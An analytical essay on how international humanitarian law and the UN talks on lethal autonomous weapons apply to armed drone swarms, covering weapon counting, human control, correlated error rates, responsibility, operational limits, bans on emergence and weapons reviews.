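A swarm of 100 armed drones that coordinate with one another could count as 100 weapons or as one. UNIDIR (2020) describes each robot in a swarm as an autonomous member that reacts according to internal rules, which suggests 100 weapons. The December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS covers a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components, which suggests that the swarm is a single weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation feared that "integrated combination" might exclude systems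 spread over separate machines. The phrase "operating together" in the adopted report fits a swarm more clearly.

The effect of a per-weapon limit depends on whether each drone or the whole swarm counts as a weapon. If each weapon may attack only once, a swarm of 100 drones may make 100 attacks when the drones are counted separately, but only one when the swarm counts as a single weapon. If each weapon may search one square kilometre, 100 separately counted drones may search 100 square kilometres, provided their areas don't overlap.

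Whether the swarm or each drone counts as the weapon can also determine whether the definition of an autonomous weapon applies. One drone might identify vehicles, a second choose among them and a third attack. A government that counted each drone separately could then claim to have no autonomous weapons, because only the swarm as a whole performs all three functions.

Limits on effects therefore make more sense if they apply to everything a commander launches for one task. Each drone still has to be reliable, because a fault in one can kill people. Some cases remain unclear. For example, if two commanders each launch a swarm with a limit of 10 attacks and the swarms merge, the combined limit could be 10 or 20.

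On the last day of the talks, the chair distinguished between a class of targets, within which the system decides what to attack, and a specific group that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, according to a United Nations transcript. This implies that a swarm sent to attack any tank it finds meets the definition. A swarm that only divides up ten tanks chosen by an officer may not, even if nobody can predict which drone will attack which tank.

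Older treaties raise similar questions. Article 36's *Swarms* (2019), a discussion paper reprinted in the group's *Envisioning Sustainable Security* (2020), points out that small armed drones do not fit neatly into existing categories. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, the Switchblade, a small flying munition, could count as a combat aircraft, a missile or a munition. Some planners imagine using swarms as mobile mines to guard a perimeter. If the law treated those drones as mines, their users would have stricter duties, such as recording where they placed them.

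### One judgement for many attacks

Article 36 originally used the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" (Moyes, 2016, *Key elements of meaningful human control*). In law, one attack can include many strikes, so the phrase doesn't settle whether a person must judge each of 100 strikes or may approve them all together. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* argues that a control requirement should limit a weapon's autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, which suggests that a person should judge each target separately.

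A single approval can hide differences between targets. Suppose 95 of 100 targets are in open country, where strikes would kill no civilians, and a strike on any of the other five would kill ten. A commander might accept the average of half a civilian death per strike but might reject each of those five strikes if asked about it separately. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, already forbids one version of this, which is bombarding clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one.

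One judgement can reasonably cover many strikes if the relevant facts are similar for every target and will probably stay the same until the last strike. Twenty military radars in an empty desert may meet this test, but twenty trucks on a public road probably do not, because other traffic comes and goes. The type of controller does not change this, because the missing information is about the surroundings.

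### When drones redistribute their targets

Suppose a commander has a ranked list of five military vehicles, the fifth of which is beside a school. Each drone attacks the highest-ranked vehicle that no other drone has claimed. The commander launches six drones and expects air defences to shoot down two, leaving four to attack the first four vehicles. If the defences shoot down only one, the fifth surviving drone attacks the vehicle beside the school, and the commander causes harm because fewer drones were lost than expected.

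Anyone who works through the rule can foresee this and remove the fifth vehicle from the list. People don't have to predict which drone will attack which target if they would accept every possible pairing. Twenty identical drones and 20 targets can be paired in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, but a commander has only 20 targets to check.

This shortcut works only if the harm from each strike does not depend on the others. Two drones that hit the same building might bring down the building next door, and destroying a bridge might trap civilian cars beside the next target. The shortcut also fails if the drones search for their own targets, because the list then describes types of object instead of particular objects.

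Article 36 is more pessimistic about prediction. The group argues that no universal model explains which emergent behaviours will arise from simple rules, so a person in charge of a swarm may not be able to predict its behaviour well enough to make the required legal and ethical assessments. In *The more than human biopolitics of swarming*, Jens Hälterlein, a media scholar at Paderborn University, goes further and argues that neither human supervision nor advance programming can remove the risk of unintended attacks. Hälterlein cites an American military analyst who finds "irreducible uncertainty" in how any change will affect a swarm.

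That claim is too strong in general, because people can prove facts about a particular rule without a universal model, and small changes in the averaging rule matter only near a threshold. The uncertainty is also partly a design choice. Hälterlein quotes a US Marine Corps officer who wanted commanders to keep their forces near the edge of being "out of control", where they adapt best. Armed forces that want swarms for this reason may be unwilling to restrict them to a list of targets that people have checked.

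### One hundred drones with a 1% error rate

Suppose 100 drones each make one attack, and each attack has a 1% chance of hitting the wrong object. The expected number of wrong attacks is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The spread around that average depends on whether the drones' errors are independent or correlated.

If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 attacks are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one wrong attack. If identical software makes all the drones fail together, the chance of any wrong attack is only 1%, but then all 100 are wrong. The middle column below shows ten groups of ten drones, in which each group fails as a unit:

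| | Independent errors | Each group of ten fails together | All 100 fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | less than 1 in 10 million | 9.6% | 1% |

A commander who asks only for the expected number cannot distinguish a likely accident involving one or two vehicles from a small chance of 100 wrong attacks, and the two call for different precautions.

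The effect of limiting a swarm's size also depends on how the drones' errors are related. Reducing the swarm from 100 drones to 20 lowers the expected number of wrong attacks from 1 to 0.2, whether the errors are independent or all the drones fail together. With independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong attack falls from 63% to 18%. If all the drones fail together, the chance stays at 1%, but the failure causes 20 wrong attacks instead of 100.

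Slowing the attack helps most when the drones' errors share a cause. If the drones attack in waves of ten and an operator halts the rest after a bad first wave, a shared fault causes ten wrong attacks instead of 100. If the errors were independent, the operator could learn little about the next wave from the first. Since a stop command may not reach every drone, designers could make each wave wait for permission, so that a lost message prevents an attack.

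Having drones check one another's decisions may help much less than it appears to. If an attack requires two out of three drones to agree, and each errs independently 1% of the time, the group makes a wrong decision in only about 0.03% of cases. If the three drones always make the same mistakes, the group is still wrong 1% of the time. Communication can also cause drones that would otherwise err independently to share a mistake, because one may report a bus as a tank and the others may accept the report.

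Shared errors also make tests less informative. After 300 independent attacks without a mistake, testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Three exercises with 100 drones each also provide 300 attacks. But if all the drones in an exercise succeed or fail together, the testers have only three independent results, and can say with the same confidence only that the error rate is below about 63%.

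Insect-inspired swarms often consist of identical drones. Two drones with the same deterministic rule and the same readings will always make the same decisions, including the same mistakes. A short rule helps designers find a shared weakness, such as a heat threshold that a warm bus would also exceed. Identical neural networks also share weaknesses, but these are harder to find. In either case, giving the drones different sensors or recognition software could prevent some shared errors, but there would be more designs to test.

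### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. For example, if its users would want to spare a truck because it carries wounded people, the presence of wounded people should change how the system behaves. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to recognise their own moral responsibility for those effects.

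Neither condition requires anyone to steer each drone, so a swarm could in principle meet both, but the two conditions can favour different controllers. A drone that attacks anything long and hot is easy to understand, which helps with tracing, but it cannot respond to the presence of wounded people. Its predictability alone therefore does not amount to control on this account. A learned recogniser might respond to a red cross on the roof, though its users may understand less well when it will fail.

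The "system" in the tracking condition includes people and institutions as well as machines. An officer can therefore respond to moral reasons on behalf of simple drones by sending them only to an area without civilians. This works while the officer's information is correct, but the drones cannot compensate if the situation changes.

Tracing responsibility for an outcome to a person is harder when no single rule produces that outcome. Suppose an engineer knows how one drone behaves, a test team has observed groups of 20, and a commander who knows the area launches 100. The drones crowd together over a village and attack there. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the usual condition that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. The engineer, the test team and the commander might each claim that this condition excuses them.

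The commander could have known that nobody had tested 100 drones, so not foreseeing what they would do is a weak excuse. Philosophers often make this point with a drunk driver, who may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for drinking before driving. Similarly, a person can be responsible for launching an untested group even if they did not foresee exactly what it would do. If the commander had reason to believe that the tests covered 100 drones, more of the responsibility falls on the people who gave that assurance.

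A court might still convict nobody after an unlawful swarm attack, because war crimes usually require intent or knowledge, although the state would remain responsible for the acts of its armed forces. Hälterlein argues that individual responsibility fits poorly with swarms, in which control is spread over people and machines, and wants new ways to govern the two together. Spreading responsibility this widely makes it hard to decide whom to question after an attack. Armed forces could reduce the problem by naming one person who must understand the swarm's tested behaviour before each launch.

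If each drone records its readings, investigators can rerun a simple controller's rules and find the step at which the group began to crowd together. They can also replay a neural network, but this may reproduce its decision without giving a reason that people can understand. Neither replay can show who should have prevented the launch.

### Limits on area, time, targets and numbers

Some participants in the debate think people can control a swarm from outside by confining it to a small area for a short time, restricting it to certain targets and capping the number of attacks. The worst possible result then depends on what is inside those limits, however the drones interact.

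A commander can reduce the risk that a civilian vehicle enters the area during a mission by shortening the mission, without knowing anything about the drones' software. Suppose that one civilian vehicle enters every hour on average, at random times. The chance that at least one arrives is about 28% in a 20-minute mission and about 3% in a two-minute mission, which is lower by a factor of nearly nine.

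But a limit does not make the attacks inside it lawful. Under a cap of ten attacks, for example, all ten could still be unlawful. A restriction to tanks works only as well as the software that recognises tanks, so the controller does matter for this type of limit. Supporters can reply that commanders should choose limits under which even the worst result would be acceptable. That is realistic on the open sea, or for a few minutes over an area that people are watching. In a city, limits that strict might leave the swarm with no useful task.

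A cap on the whole group also raises a technical problem. If 100 drones share ten permissions to attack and lose radio contact, one may attack after the others have used all ten. Designers could instead give one permission to each of ten drones before launch. This works without radio, but if one of those ten crashes before attacking, the swarm loses that permission.

Caps on swarm size also conflict with one of the main reasons for building swarms. Article 36 discusses the legal scholar Maziar Homayounnejad's proposals for technical standards, which could include a maximum swarm size. Homayounnejad concedes that technical measures may work against the aim of making huge numbers of explosive drones cheaply.

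A simple controller adds little here, because a verified monitor can enforce a boundary or a timer on a drone with any controller. Neither the controller nor the monitor gives the commander information about who is inside the boundary.

### A ban on emergent coordination

The opposite position is that states should prohibit weapons whose members coordinate through emergence, because nobody can approve an outcome that isn't in the rules. Article 36 reports that some participants at a 2016 CCW meeting of experts thought swarms would be "inherently unpredictable". According to Acheson, one delegation at an online consultation in January 2026 wanted a ban on unpredictable systems in general. Article 36 has not called for a ban on emergence. In 2019 the group thought a separate political process on swarms might not be useful yet, and preferred rules on autonomous weapons and armed drones.

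A general ban on emergent behaviour would cover too much. Drones that wait for one another at a narrow gate show emergent behaviour, and this may prevent collisions. Engineers have also proved useful facts about some emergent groups, and a centrally planned attack can be unpredictable if its recognition software is poor. Inspectors would struggle to apply the ban because they cannot identify emergence by watching a swarm.

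A narrower ban could allow emergent movement but not emergent targeting. For example, a drone might adjust its path in response to its neighbours but attack only objects that a person had approved individually. This would have prevented the attack beside the school if someone had checked the fifth vehicle. It would also prohibit swarms that find their own targets, the kind some armed forces want most.

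Movement and targeting are hard to separate completely, because a drone can attack only what it can reach. If the drones are allowed to attack only particular approved vehicles, a decoy that draws the flock away may prevent the attack, but it will not make them attack a new object. If they are allowed to attack any tank they find, the same decoy could lead them to a village where their software mistakes a tractor for a tank. The narrower ban therefore depends on limiting the drones to a list of particular objects.

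Insect-inspired swarms rely heavily on emergent behaviour, so a general ban on it could prohibit drones that follow three readable rules while permitting a central planner that uses a neural network nobody fully understands. An exception for group behaviour that engineers have proved safe would favour short rules, which are usually easier to analyse. It would not help a swarm with short rules if its targeting depended on an unreliable sensor.

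### Human command and advance directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the Australian researchers Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the idea of human control with human command. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them too closely. Their model is mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task.

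Devitt proposes recording such decisions before a mission in an "advance control directive". It would state what an autonomous weapon may do when events happen too quickly, too slowly or in too many places for people to follow, much as an advance care directive states which treatments a person would want if they could no longer decide.

The people responsible would first work with the system in training, trials and simulation. For a swarm, they would break the swarm's decisions into parts people can understand, run it through many risky situations and study how the results varied. A directive might then allow attacks on six listed rocket launchers before 6 a.m., with no more than six strikes, and require the drones to return if three lose contact. After an incident, investigators could compare what happened with what people had authorised.

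The comparison with medicine has a serious weakness. A patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, while a commander's puts other people at risk. A doctor or relative can also interpret an unclear instruction, but a drone cannot ask what the commander meant. The comparison with mission command has the same difficulty. A lieutenant who finds refugees sheltering beside a launcher can see why the order no longer makes sense and refuse it. A drone can respond to the refugees only if its designers gave it a way to detect them and a rule for that case.

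Directives could forbid drones to attack in any situation the directives do not cover. Gaps would then usually cause missed attacks instead of wrongful ones. However, the drone would have to recognise that a situation is not covered. If its camera cannot detect refugees under a roof, the scene will look the same as one in which the commander authorised an attack. Devitt also acknowledges that a directive may not explain emergent behaviour, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

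Command and control may differ less than these researchers suggest, because supporters of human control do not necessarily want someone to steer every drone. In Geneva, Türkiye accepted the wording on control and human judgement on the understanding that it does not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. Limits that people set before launch could count as control under Türkiye's reading and as command under Devitt's.

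A directive is easier to write for a controller with few states, because people can list what a drone will do in each state and test more of the combinations. But mission command depends on subordinates who understand a purpose and adapt to it. A minimal-cognition controller can do neither, and follows its rules even when they no longer serve the commander's purpose. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can satisfy several principles of mission command.

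### Existing law and weapons reviews

The remaining position is that states need no new standard. International humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. If a government's reviewers cannot establish that people can use a swarm lawfully, they should reject it. According to the campaign group Article 36, the military analyst Paul Scharre thinks better technology, training and operating methods can address many of the problems with swarms.

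Swarms are difficult to review because their size and membership change. A swarm of up to 100 drones of four types has about 4.6 million possible combinations, before counting software updates. Results from one size may not apply to another. In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, robot swarms became less reliable as they grew, so a review of ten drones could overstate the reliability of 40.

Reviewers can approve a range of conditions instead of a single weapon. They might permit 20 to 40 drones of one type in winds below a stated speed, and treat anything outside that range as a new weapon. This is reasonable if tests or proofs cover the whole range, including swarms that have lost some members. Short rules help because engineers can sometimes prove that a property holds for every swarm size, and reviewers can see which rule has changed after an update. Reviewers would still have to rely on tests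 for target recognition.

A more basic objection is that each government reviews its own weapons, often in secret, and two governments may disagree about how much predictability the law requires. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* criticises national reviews as a response to autonomous weapons, but the group's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) considers how strengthened reviews could help carry out a future rule on human control. The two positions are compatible because reviewers working separately can apply a shared rule but cannot create one.

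Defenders of the current system can answer that a new treaty would not end military secrecy, and that reviewers would still disagree over vague words such as "control". This argument works well against a vague treaty but less well against one with measurable requirements, such as a maximum duration or a record of every engagement. The Review Conference in November 2026 left open whether future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). For now, a swarm's legality depends on existing law and on how strictly each government applies it.
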